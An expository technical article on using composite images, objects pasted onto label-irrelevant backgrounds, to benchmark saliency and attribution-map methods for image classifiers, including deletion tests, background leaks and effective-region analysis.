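# Composite image benchmarks for attribution maps: a labelled object on an irrelevant background

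## Attribution maps and the missing correct answer

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel of an input image by its importance to a model's output. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image and use it to check whether a classifier bases its decision on the right part of the picture, such as the lesion in a scan rather than the lettering in the corner. There are many methods for computing these maps, and they often give different maps for the same image and model. Composite image benchmarks are one way to test which methods are trustworthy. A composite image shows an object pasted or blended into a separately chosen background. The object determines the label and the background is irrelevant to it, so a good map should mark the object, whereas an ordinary photograph has no such known region to check a map against.

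### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a colour image as a list of numbers $x$, three for each pixel, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes. The training data included a label for each whole photograph but not the location of the object in it.

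A network computes its scores from the pixels through many layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the units below it and, in most networks of this kind, passes the result through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The score is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, so nobody can read a pixel's importance off the weights. An attribution method tries to recover that importance. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution for a network $F$, an input $x$ and a neutral baseline input $x'$ as a vector $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and attribution methods differ in how they calculate it.

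### Seven ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient map with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Near a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient of the class score as its weights.

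Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the pixel:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map can never mark a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

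Both of these maps can also miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline (for images, usually an all-black picture) to the input:

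$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution to $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

SmoothGrad deals with a different nuisance, the speckle in raw gradient maps. It averages the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

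$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes the gradient backwards through the network with an extra filter at every ReLU. The backward signal $R$ passes only where the unit's forward input $z$ and the signal itself are both positive:

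$$R_i^{\text{below}} = \mathbf 1[z_i > 0]\;\mathbf 1[R_i^{\text{above}} > 0]\; R_i^{\text{above}}$$

The resulting pictures are sharp, but they are no longer true gradients of anything the network computes.

Grad-CAM works in a late layer of a convolutional network, where each channel $A^k$ is a small grid showing where some pattern occurs in the image. It weights each channel by its average gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part:

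$$\alpha_k^c = \frac1Z \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the VGG network used in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the map has only 14 by 14 cells and has to be enlarged to the size of the image, so it looks like a soft blob.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit $k$ shares out its relevance $R_k$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied, the activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

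$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores sum to the prediction. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines the method by such constraints, which more than one sharing rule can meet. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the rule above gives gradient times input if all activations are piecewise linear and the denominators include the bias terms.

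### Why nobody can mark the map

These methods generally produce different maps for the same photograph and network. Judging which map is best requires knowing which pixels the network used. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this is circular, because anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need a method to estimate it.

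A person's outline of the object can't be treated as the correct attribution map, because a network that labels a photograph "bird" may be relying partly on the trees. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that many ImageNet classes appear mostly against one kind of background. The same problem arose when Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly and the map also highlighted the leaf. The method may have been wrong, or the network may have learned that these butterflies sit on leaves, in which case the map was correct. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the method from faults in the model, or either of these from artefacts of altering the image.

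Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds of ground truth in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The ground truth of the data is the set of features that determine the label in the process that produced the images. The ground truth of the model is the set of features that influence the trained model's prediction, even if the model has learned to use the wrong ones. An attribution map describes the model, so it has to match the ground truth of the model.

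Domeniconi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an accurate attribution map looks wrong to an expert. A network learns to say whether an X-ray contains a tumour, and every image with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom. The cross predicts the label, so the network classifies by the cross. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlighting the cross will call it a bad map, even though it accurately shows how a bad model classifies. A map that highlighted the tumour would look far better, but it would be wrong and would hide the network's reliance on the cross, which is the fault that most needs to be found.

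*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language systems, gives the usual terms for judging explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will mistake it for the model's reasoning.

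Some methods produce plausible maps for reasons that have little to do with the model. For instance, multiplying a gradient by the input can copy a sharp edge from the photograph into the map even if the gradient has no edge there. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) warn that an object's edges may be visually appealing but play no part in the prediction. Yet for years people normally judged maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they looked through 200 random images and preferred maps whose highlights stayed on the object. That preference is reasonable if the network uses the object, but whether it does is in doubt, and on the X-rays with the cross the preference would pick the wrong map. The scattered pixels in a raw gradient map raise the same doubt, because they might be noise or might be what the network relies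 on.

Mathematical requirements such as completeness rule out some methods but do not single out one correct map. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik rule from economics gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective, so even knowing the function completely may not determine each input's share. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a model-randomization check, which compares a trained network's maps with those of a network with random weights. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but it does not supply the correct map either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the check's outcome depends on the data.

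### Why deleting pixels does not settle it

An obvious remedy is to paint over the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure the change in the class score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. But a photograph with patches painted over is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail on it for that reason alone.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classifies 76.68% of clean ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop occurred because the damaged images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

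The result of a deletion test also depends on how the pixels are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a breast MRI classifier built on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them through weights called attention. They scored each attribution method by the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence as patches were deleted, where lower is better. When they blacked out the patches, the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and deletion in random order scored 0.355. When they removed the patches from the attention computation instead, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. A tester who used only black patches would have concluded that the maps were no better than random order. The two leading methods also changed order between the two kinds of deletion,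 though by less than the margin of error.

Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses retraining so that images with deleted pixels are no longer unfamiliar to the network. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and records how far accuracy drops. But the new network is not the one the map describes, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It may find the same information in other pixels that the old one did not rely on. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), it can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue.

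A map's shape also affects its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps and ran the benchmark again. The average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses neither the network nor the image and so cannot add information about the network. Their experiment with random deletion suggests that blurring helps because it makes the deleted regions more compact. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted half the pixels one by one at random, but 28% when they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither deletion used any information about the network, but the rectangle destroyed more of the bird than the scattered pixels did.

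### A test with a known answer

With composite images, the experimenter decides in advance which pixels can help predict the label, instead of working out afterwards which ones mattered. Suppose the task is to name an animal, and each picture shows an animal pasted into a scene drawn from the same pool for every animal. The scene is then useless for the task, so a map that gives it high importance is suspect. The maps come from the original model and the test images look like the training images, so neither objection to deletion applies. Yang and Kim gave this as a reason for building BAM, their dataset of objects pasted into scenes. The test also avoids the dispute over exact shares of credit, since it checks only whether the credit falls on the object.

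A composite benchmark works only if the object alone predicts the label. If forests appear behind birds more often than behind dogs, a model can use the forest as evidence, and a map that marks the trees may be correct.

The benchmark is valid only if the model uses the labelled object. Pasting that object onto an irrelevant background establishes which part of the image determines the label, but a network can still learn to rely on something the experimenter overlooked, as with the cross on the X-ray. The experimenter therefore needs separate evidence that the model uses the object.

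Finally, the benchmark needs a score that compares the map with the mask, the array that marks which pixels belong to the object. Choosing one takes some care because methods output values on different scales, and only some produce negative values. A score that only penalised importance on the background would also give full marks to a map of all zeros.

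## How the composite images are built

An experimenter builds a composite image in four steps: choose an object and its mask, choose a background, set the object's size and position, and combine the object with the background. A mistake at any step can give the network a second way to predict the label, so a good map might mark regions other than the object.

### Objects and backgrounds

The object may be a computer drawing or a cut-out from a photograph. A drawing comes with an exact mask because the program that made it has the coordinates of every pixel. A cut-out needs a hand-traced outline. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, BAM takes its objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes such outlines.

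Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, gives unusually exact rules for the first three steps. Li accepts a COCO object only if its bounding box is at least 96 pixels on the longer side and the object fills at least a quarter of the box. Each background is a square crop with no annotated objects, in which one material, such as grass or sea, covers at least 90% of the pixels. Li then scales every object to 134 pixels on its longer side and centres it on a 224 × 224 pixel canvas.

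Fixing the object's size and position stops them from differing between classes. But if every object is in the middle, a map that always marks the centre would score well whatever the network had learned. Placing objects at random avoids this problem, as long as the range of positions is the same for every class.

### Pasting and blending

Pasting takes each pixel either from the object or from the background:

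$$x = m \odot o + (1-m) \odot b$$

Here $o$ is the picture of the object, $b$ is the background, $m$ is the mask (1 on the object, 0 elsewhere) and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The object completely hides the background behind it, and the brightness jumps at the outline. The size of the jump depends on both the object and the background. An object of brightness 0.8 differs by 0.5 from a background of 0.3, but by only 0.05 from a background of 0.75. The jump is also sharper than most edges in real photographs, so experimenters often let $m$ take values between 0 and 1 near the outline, which makes those pixels a weighted average of object and background.

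The same formula is useful when a neural network draws the object. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) add generated lesions to healthy brain scans, inside boxes that the user can position. One of their two generators also slightly alters pixels outside the boxes, and a classifier could learn to detect those changes instead of the lesion, so they restore the healthy scan's pixels outside the boxes. The healthy and lesioned versions of a scan then differ only inside the boxes. A lesion may fill only part of its box, so the mask can be larger than the lesion.

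Weighted blending adds the two pictures together instead:

$$x = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\, n$$

*XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark with tetrominoes (shapes made of four blocks), builds each image as a weighted sum of a signal $s$, which is the object on a background of zeros, and noise $n$. A pixel equals $(1-\alpha)n$ outside the object and $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)n$ inside it, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, so the noise is present inside the object too. With $s = 1$ and average noise of 0.5, the average brightness is 0.4 outside and 0.6 inside when $\alpha = 0.2$, and 0.25 outside and 0.75 inside when $\alpha = 0.5$. The experimenter can therefore set the contrast by choosing $\alpha$, and the ratio of signal to noise grows as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. *XAI-TRIS* also smooths the shapes, which spreads each edge over several pixels.

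Blending leaves noise in the object's pixels, which can make the background useful to the network. If the noise varies smoothly, the pixels just outside the object resemble the noise inside it, and the network can use them to subtract that noise. These pixels are suppressors, meaning they are independent of the label but still improve the prediction. Pasting the object with a hard mask avoids this because it leaves no noise in the object to subtract.

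One variant multiplies the background by a map that equals 1 everywhere except at the object. The object's contrast is then proportional to the brightness of the background beneath it. A map value of 0.7 darkens a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.24, but a pixel of brightness 0.1 by only 0.03. The same object can therefore be easy to see in one place and nearly invisible in another.

### Keeping the background independent of the label

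Whichever formula the experimenter uses, the background must have the same distribution in every class:

$$P(b \mid y = c) = P(b) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Every property of the background, including its average brightness and texture, must be irrelevant to the label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes how this condition fails when the background determines another attribute, such as the type of landscape, that correlates with the label in the training data. A classifier can then use that attribute as a shortcut.

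Suppose a dataset has 100 birds and 100 dogs, and the backgrounds are forests and beaches in these numbers:

| | Forest | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 80 | 20 |
| Dogs | 20 | 80 |

A model given only the background does best by answering "bird" for every forest and "dog" for every beach. This rule is right for the 80 birds in forests and the 80 dogs on beaches, or 80% of the 200 images. If each combination of animal and background has 50 images instead, the rule is right for 50% of them, the same as chance. A network trained on the 80/20 images may use the background, even though the animal alone is enough to determine the label.

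Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, show how much a real network can rely on such a cue. They trained a network on photographs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The probability that it gave a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on both test sets.

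Some datasets deliberately make the background predictive of the class, to create a shortcut whose location is known. In the Squares images of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the brightness of a small red square determines the class. The "poisoned" versions also tie the brightness of the background to the class.

Drawing backgrounds at random satisfies the condition only on average, so a small dataset may be noticeably unbalanced by chance. Li avoids this by placing every object once on each kind of background. There are eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, with 100 examples of each kind. This gives 6,400 composites, with 100 for each combination of object kind and background kind.

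Balancing the test images does not make the background irrelevant to a network that learned from unbalanced ones. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When networks trained on ordinary photographs were tested on objects with swapped backgrounds, their accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points lower with a background from a random class than with one from the object's own class.

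A network trained on objects with random backgrounds was right only 15% of the time on backgrounds alone, and on two example images its saliency maps marked more of the object. A benchmark for attribution maps should therefore randomise the backgrounds in the training images too.

### What each kind of background tests

A flat-colour background gives the easiest test, because the object is the only structure in the picture. It can also inflate the scores of some methods. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always assign zero attribution to black pixels, so neither can wrongly mark a black background, even if its maps would be poor on other backgrounds. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) replaced black backgrounds with natural photographs and found that scores fell for all the methods, even on the simplest tasks.

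A background of random noise adds variation but depicts nothing. White noise has no shapes for an attribution map to highlight by mistake, because each pixel varies independently. In correlated noise, neighbouring pixels vary together and form blobs that can look like objects. *XAI-TRIS* offers white noise, correlated noise and ImageNet photographs as backgrounds, so experimenters can compare them on the same task.

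*Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) compares two backgrounds, slices of real brain scans and Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like random texture. The networks had to distinguish images with two round lesions from images with none. Budding and colleagues multiplied the lesions, each 10 pixels across, into backgrounds of 140 by 192 pixels. They used identical lesion masks on both backgrounds and cut the Perlin noise to the outline of a brain, so that the two datasets differed only in texture. Accuracy on new images averaged 98% with Perlin noise and 94% with brain scans.

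The background greatly changed the maps. The plain gradient and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave clearer maps on brain scans, while guided backpropagation gave clearer maps on Perlin noise. The maps from guided backpropagation and two other methods largely reproduced the background. Several methods, including the plain gradient, also marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on brain scans. However, each background had its own trained network, so some of the difference may come from the networks rather than from how the methods handle texture. Many of the observations are also based on a few example maps.

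Wilming and colleagues object that hand-made shapes like these are not representative of real disease. Their generated lesions have irregular outlines and usually merge with the surrounding tissue, but the evidence that they are more realistic is weak. The generators were trained on scans whose lesions were themselves artificial, made from smoothed noise. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, one generator's output was 41.69 from the scans with lesions, almost the same as the 41.75 for healthy scans. Wilming and colleagues explain that the measure mostly reflects the unchanged healthy brain that fills most of each image, so the case for realism rests on visual inspection.

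Other objects make a harder background because the network has learned to recognise them too. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, placed two or four handwritten digits in one image. The smallest digit gave the label and the larger ones were distractors, so a map that marked anything digit-like would fail the test.

Zhmoginov and colleagues used the images to test a network that learns to hide as much of the picture as possible while still letting a classifier predict the label from the rest. In most runs, accuracy was about 95% with two digits and 90% with four, and the network nearly always hid everything except the area around the small digit. The network's mask is part of the model, so the result does not apply to attribution maps computed afterwards for an ordinary classifier.

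If the network has to compare the digits in an image to find the smallest, the large ones affect its decision even though they carry no information about the label. Giving the small digit a fixed size that no other digit has would prevent this.

Zhmoginov and colleagues also showed that a mask can encode the label. They added four solid rectangles to images of a single digit. The network often hid the digit completely and showed a different choice of rectangles for each class, and the classifier was still right about 99% of the time. When the researchers uncovered extra random patches of the image, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. After they added such patches during training, the masks mainly showed the digit.

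Photographs are the most realistic backgrounds, but they are the hardest to control because they contain edges, textures and objects that the benchmark's designers didn't choose. Domeniconi and colleagues draw simple shapes over pages from "Where's Waldo?", which are similarly cluttered.

### When only part of the object matters

The mask marks the whole object, but the network may need only part of it to identify the class. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan built a dataset that marks the distinguishing feature separately from the rest of the object. A program draws nine types of cell on three types of background, and a tenth class has no cell. Some types differ only in the colour of their border, others in a bar or a plus sign inside, and others in the number of tails. The reference map gives 0.9 to the distinguishing feature, 0.4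 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background.

Tjoa and Guan trained three networks, which reached 95 to 99% accuracy, and compared eight attribution methods on them. Most methods found only a small part of the region marked in the reference map. They tended to highlight the border of the cell and leave the inside blank. This may not be a fault of the methods, since a network that recognises a cell by its border does not need the inside. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that the reference map depends on human judgement. Images in the empty class also have no correct region to mark, because their label depends on something being absent. Budding and colleagues had the same problem and scored only the images with lesions.

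Networks usually process very large images, such as microscope slides, in small patches. In training, every patch gets the label of the whole image, even if the patch shows nothing relevant. Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick (2022), in *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers and Their Explanations*, made synthetic controls for this setting, with six tasks of about 100 training and 100 test images each. In one task, the objects are black in one class and white in the other. In another, both classes contain the same white shapes, but one class has small black circles inside them. A seventh dataset uses cell outlines from 184 images of two types of lung cancer.

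VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, was compared with a version that adds an attention mechanism. The score, from 0 to 1, was the overlap between the thresholded attribution map and the correct region. The attention network scored between 0.35 and 0.69 on the seven datasets. VGG-19 scored 0.48 on the black and white objects and exactly 0 on the other six datasets, although it classified some of those images well.

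The zeros seem to come from maps with nothing left after thresholding. The cut-off was twice the map's average, so the zeros may partly reflect the threshold. Machiraju and colleagues also removed all background patches before training. They point out that this inflates the scores and prevents the model from learning shortcuts from the background. The benchmark therefore tests whether a map finds the right part of the foreground, but not whether it wrongly marks the background.

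### Leaks and their controls

A leak is anything besides the object that reveals the label, such as a cut-out edge. If one class contains pasted objects and the other contains untouched photographs, a network can detect the cut instead of recognising the object. Pasting something into the images of every class fixes this. To check the effect of pasting alone, an experimenter can cut an object out and paste it back onto its own photograph. Xiao and colleagues used a similar control by comparing two kinds of swapped background, since both sets of images had cut edges.

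An object's size and brightness can leak its label if they differ by class. If the birds are generally smaller than the dogs, for example, a network can learn to tell them apart by size alone. The experimenter has to equalise these properties across classes, or at least check that they do not predict the label. Showing the object alone on grey is a useful test of whether the network can name it without any background, but it cannot expose a size leak, because the object keeps its size.

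If the background already contains an object of the labelled kind, such as a bus in the street behind a pasted bus, the mask covers only one of the two regions that predict the label. If such backgrounds are more common in one class, the independence condition also fails. Li's rule against annotated objects in the background prevents both problems if the annotations are complete.

Testing the background alone can reveal leaks that the experimenter did not think of. *ICONIC-444* (2026) applied this check to photographs of almonds by painting the almonds over in blue. Networks trained on the normal images were then right only about 14% of the time. They might have ignored a clue in the background because the almonds were enough, so it is stronger evidence against a leak that a network trained on the painted-over images, with no almonds to learn from, also did poorly. A blank silhouette still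 shows the object's shape, so Xiao and colleagues also tried black boxes and boxes filled with pieces of the surrounding background.

An image can leak its class through details people can't see. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that common datasets for detecting AI-generated images store the real pictures as JPEG files and the generated ones as PNG. A network can tell the classes apart by traces of compression, and a faithful attribution map would then highlight those traces rather than signs that the image was generated.

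Finally, a network can memorise particular backgrounds together with their training labels. Domeniconi and colleagues use different background pages for training and test images, so high accuracy on the test images cannot come from memorised backgrounds.

Li's study uses several of these controls, though it measures accuracy rather than attribution maps. It shows 40 existing networks, all trained on ordinary photographs, each object in its original photograph, on grey, and pasted back onto its own surroundings. The main tests exclude any network whose number of correct answers changes by more than 8 in 800 after pasting back. On new photographs, 14 of the 20 networks in the test group passed. For these networks, pasting still made between 3 and 11 right answers wrong and between 3 and 16 wrong answers right.

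The backgrounds still had large effects. Across 20 networks, putting an aeroplane on a building lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points compared with putting the same aeroplane on grey. Clouds lowered it by only 4 points, and no background made much difference to dogs. Li then gave each kind of object its own kind of background, using the combination that was hardest for these networks, and tested 14 other networks on it. Their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were paired at random. Blurring the cut edges hardly changed the drop, so sharp outlines are unlikely to be the cause.

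It is less clear why the networks do so badly on aeroplanes with buildings behind them. The combination is not rare, since buildings appear in 37% of COCO's aeroplane photographs, but the aeroplane may be harder to see against a building. Because the building changed the networks' answers, an attribution map that marks it could be accurate, even though Li's design makes the background irrelevant to the label.

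## Checking that the model really uses the object

Scoring an attribution map against the object's mask rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Only the object predicts the label.
2. The network is accurate on new images.
3. So the network uses the object.
4. So a correct map marks the object.

If the images are built so that only the object predicts the label, a network that scores above chance on a test set must use something about the object. It may still use only part of the object, or be influenced by the background as well. The mask marks where the information about the label is, but an attribution map should show what the network uses, and the two can differ even when accuracy is perfect.

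### What high accuracy leaves open

A network that tells squares from circles might use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners, and each strategy could reach 100% accuracy. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a dataset of two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other has a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Each shape reveals its image's class, so both shapes in an image belong to the ground truth of the data.

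The trained network classified the two images perfectly. Zhang and colleagues then showed it the edge shapes and the central shapes separately. It was right every time with the edge shapes, but only half the time with the central ones, which is no better than guessing. An accurate map for this network would leave the central shape blank, so it would score lower when compared with a mask of both shapes.

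Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network completely ignored the central shapes. The test doesn't quite prove this, since the network may have given more weight to the absence of an edge shape than to the shape in the centre. Real benchmarks also have far more than two training images, but more images do not help if one part of the object is always enough to identify it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that learning theory does not guarantee that a trained network will use every informative feature. If a bird's beak and its feet both identify the species, the network may use only the beak.

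Accuracy is even weaker evidence that the network ignores the background. Suppose a network separates birds from dogs with the score

$$S = 4o + b$$

where $o$ is $+1$ for a bird and $-1$ for a dog, and $b$ is a property of the background, such as its brightness, that varies between $-2$ and $2$ independently of the animal. The network answers "bird" if $S$ is positive. It is always right, because $b$ is never large enough to change the sign. Yet the score for the same bird ranges from 2 to 6 depending on the background. An attribution map explains the score, so a faithful map would give the background some importance, even though the background is useless for the task.

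### The effective region

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, worked out how accurate a network must be before one can conclude that it uses a particular region. In their running example, which resembles the X-rays with the cross, a watermark appears on the cancer cases, so an accurate network might use either the watermark or the tumour. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background matched the class perfectly, they found that a network could be highly accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. High accuracy therefore could not show which of the two it used on the full images.

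To settle the question, they make the original features less useful. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite label. A network that ignores the watermark can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

The watermark is added afterwards, according to the new labels. A network whose expected accuracy is above the limit $p^*$ must be using the watermark. With $r = 0.8$, an accuracy of 90% shows that the network uses the watermark, though it may also use the tumour. With $r = 0.5$, the tumour doesn't help predict the label, so any expected accuracy above 50% must come from the watermark. On a small test set, a network can exceed the limit by chance. With 200 images and a limit of 50%, a network that ignores the watermark has about a 0.3% chance of scoring 60% or more.

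In a composite image with an irrelevant background, the background is like the tumour at $r = 0.5$. With $K$ equally common classes, a network that uses only the background is right $1/K$ of the time, so any accuracy reliably above that shows some use of the object. Showing that the network uses the object in nearly every image takes a much higher accuracy. Suppose that on a fraction $q$ of the backgrounds the network ignores the object altogether. Its accuracy is then at most $(1-q) + q/K$, which gives

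$$q \le \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}}{1 - 1/K}$$

A two-class network with 95% accuracy could be ignoring the object in up to 10% of the images. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2%.

Zhou and colleagues call the pixels that a manipulation changes its effective region. A map should be compared with the joint effective region, which combines the pixels changed by any manipulation that the image could have received. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can classify all of them using only the top. For a negative image, the correct map for that network marks the empty top edge, because the output depends on the watermark's absence there.

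The same thing can happen with pasted objects. If a centred dog covers pixels that a centred bird leaves free, a network can recognise the bird partly by the absence of a dog in those pixels. Those pixels are outside the bird's mask but inside the combined outline of all the objects. If the objects can appear anywhere, the joint effective region may be the whole image.

*XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of small tests for attribution methods. Its tests on tables of numbers come with hand-made models, but its image tests do not, so it uses the object's mask as the reference for images. It widens the mask by a three-pixel contour because a network that detects edges also uses pixels just outside the object's outline.

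Useful information can come only from the effective region, but the network may use only part of it, so a map that leaves some of the region blank may be correct. High importance outside the region is more suspicious, but even this can be accurate if the background shifts the score without changing the answer, as in the bird and dog example.

Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on 100 networks trained on photographs of easily confused bird species. They randomised the labels with $r = 0.5$ and then altered the images of one class by blurring, a watermark or one of three other changes. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all their useful information had to come from the alteration. None of the methods consistently put almost all the importance in the effective region. SHAP, which hides many combinations of image regions and estimates each region's average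 effect on the output, did best. On average it put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, where an uninformative map would have put 40%. The methods also detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

### Simulated reasoning

The effective region shows where the evidence can lie, but not how a network combines it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* introduced SMERF, a framework that uses the training data to force a network to follow a chosen rule. Each 64 by 64 pixel image contains an A, a B or no letter, and neither, one or both of two boxes, which gives twelve combinations. The letter stands for the object that people expect the network to use, and the boxes stand for the object's context, such as a player and a glove in a photograph of a baseball bat.

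Under a simple rule, either the letter or the first box alone decides the label, and the other objects are distractors. Under a complex rule, the relevant object depends on what else is in the picture. In one such rule, the second box matters if the first box is present, and the letter matters otherwise. This corresponds to a network that relies on a glove if the photograph contains a player and on the bat itself if it does not.

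A network could have high average accuracy while following a different rule and failing on a few combinations. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately for every combination with a defined label. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the two simple rules and between 90% and 100% for the five complex ones. A network that used only the letter could not have reached these accuracies, because it would have failed on many images with the first box.

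The main score was the share of a map's importance that fell on the relevant objects, with 0.5 as the threshold for a good map. Most methods averaged above 0.5 under the simple rules, but all of them averaged below it under the complex rules. Scores dropped similarly on two larger standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and on networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image, though plain gradients and SmoothGrad did better on the adversarially trained networks under the simple rules.

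Some of the drop may come from the reference regions rather than the maps. For the complex rule described above, 13 of the 15 methods had their lowest score on images with the first box and the letter B but no second box. The reference map marks only the first box, but the network's answer also depends on the second box being absent, and evidence of its absence could be anywhere in the picture. Still, this cannot explain why most methods gave more importance to the letter than to the first box, since the letter was irrelevant in those images.

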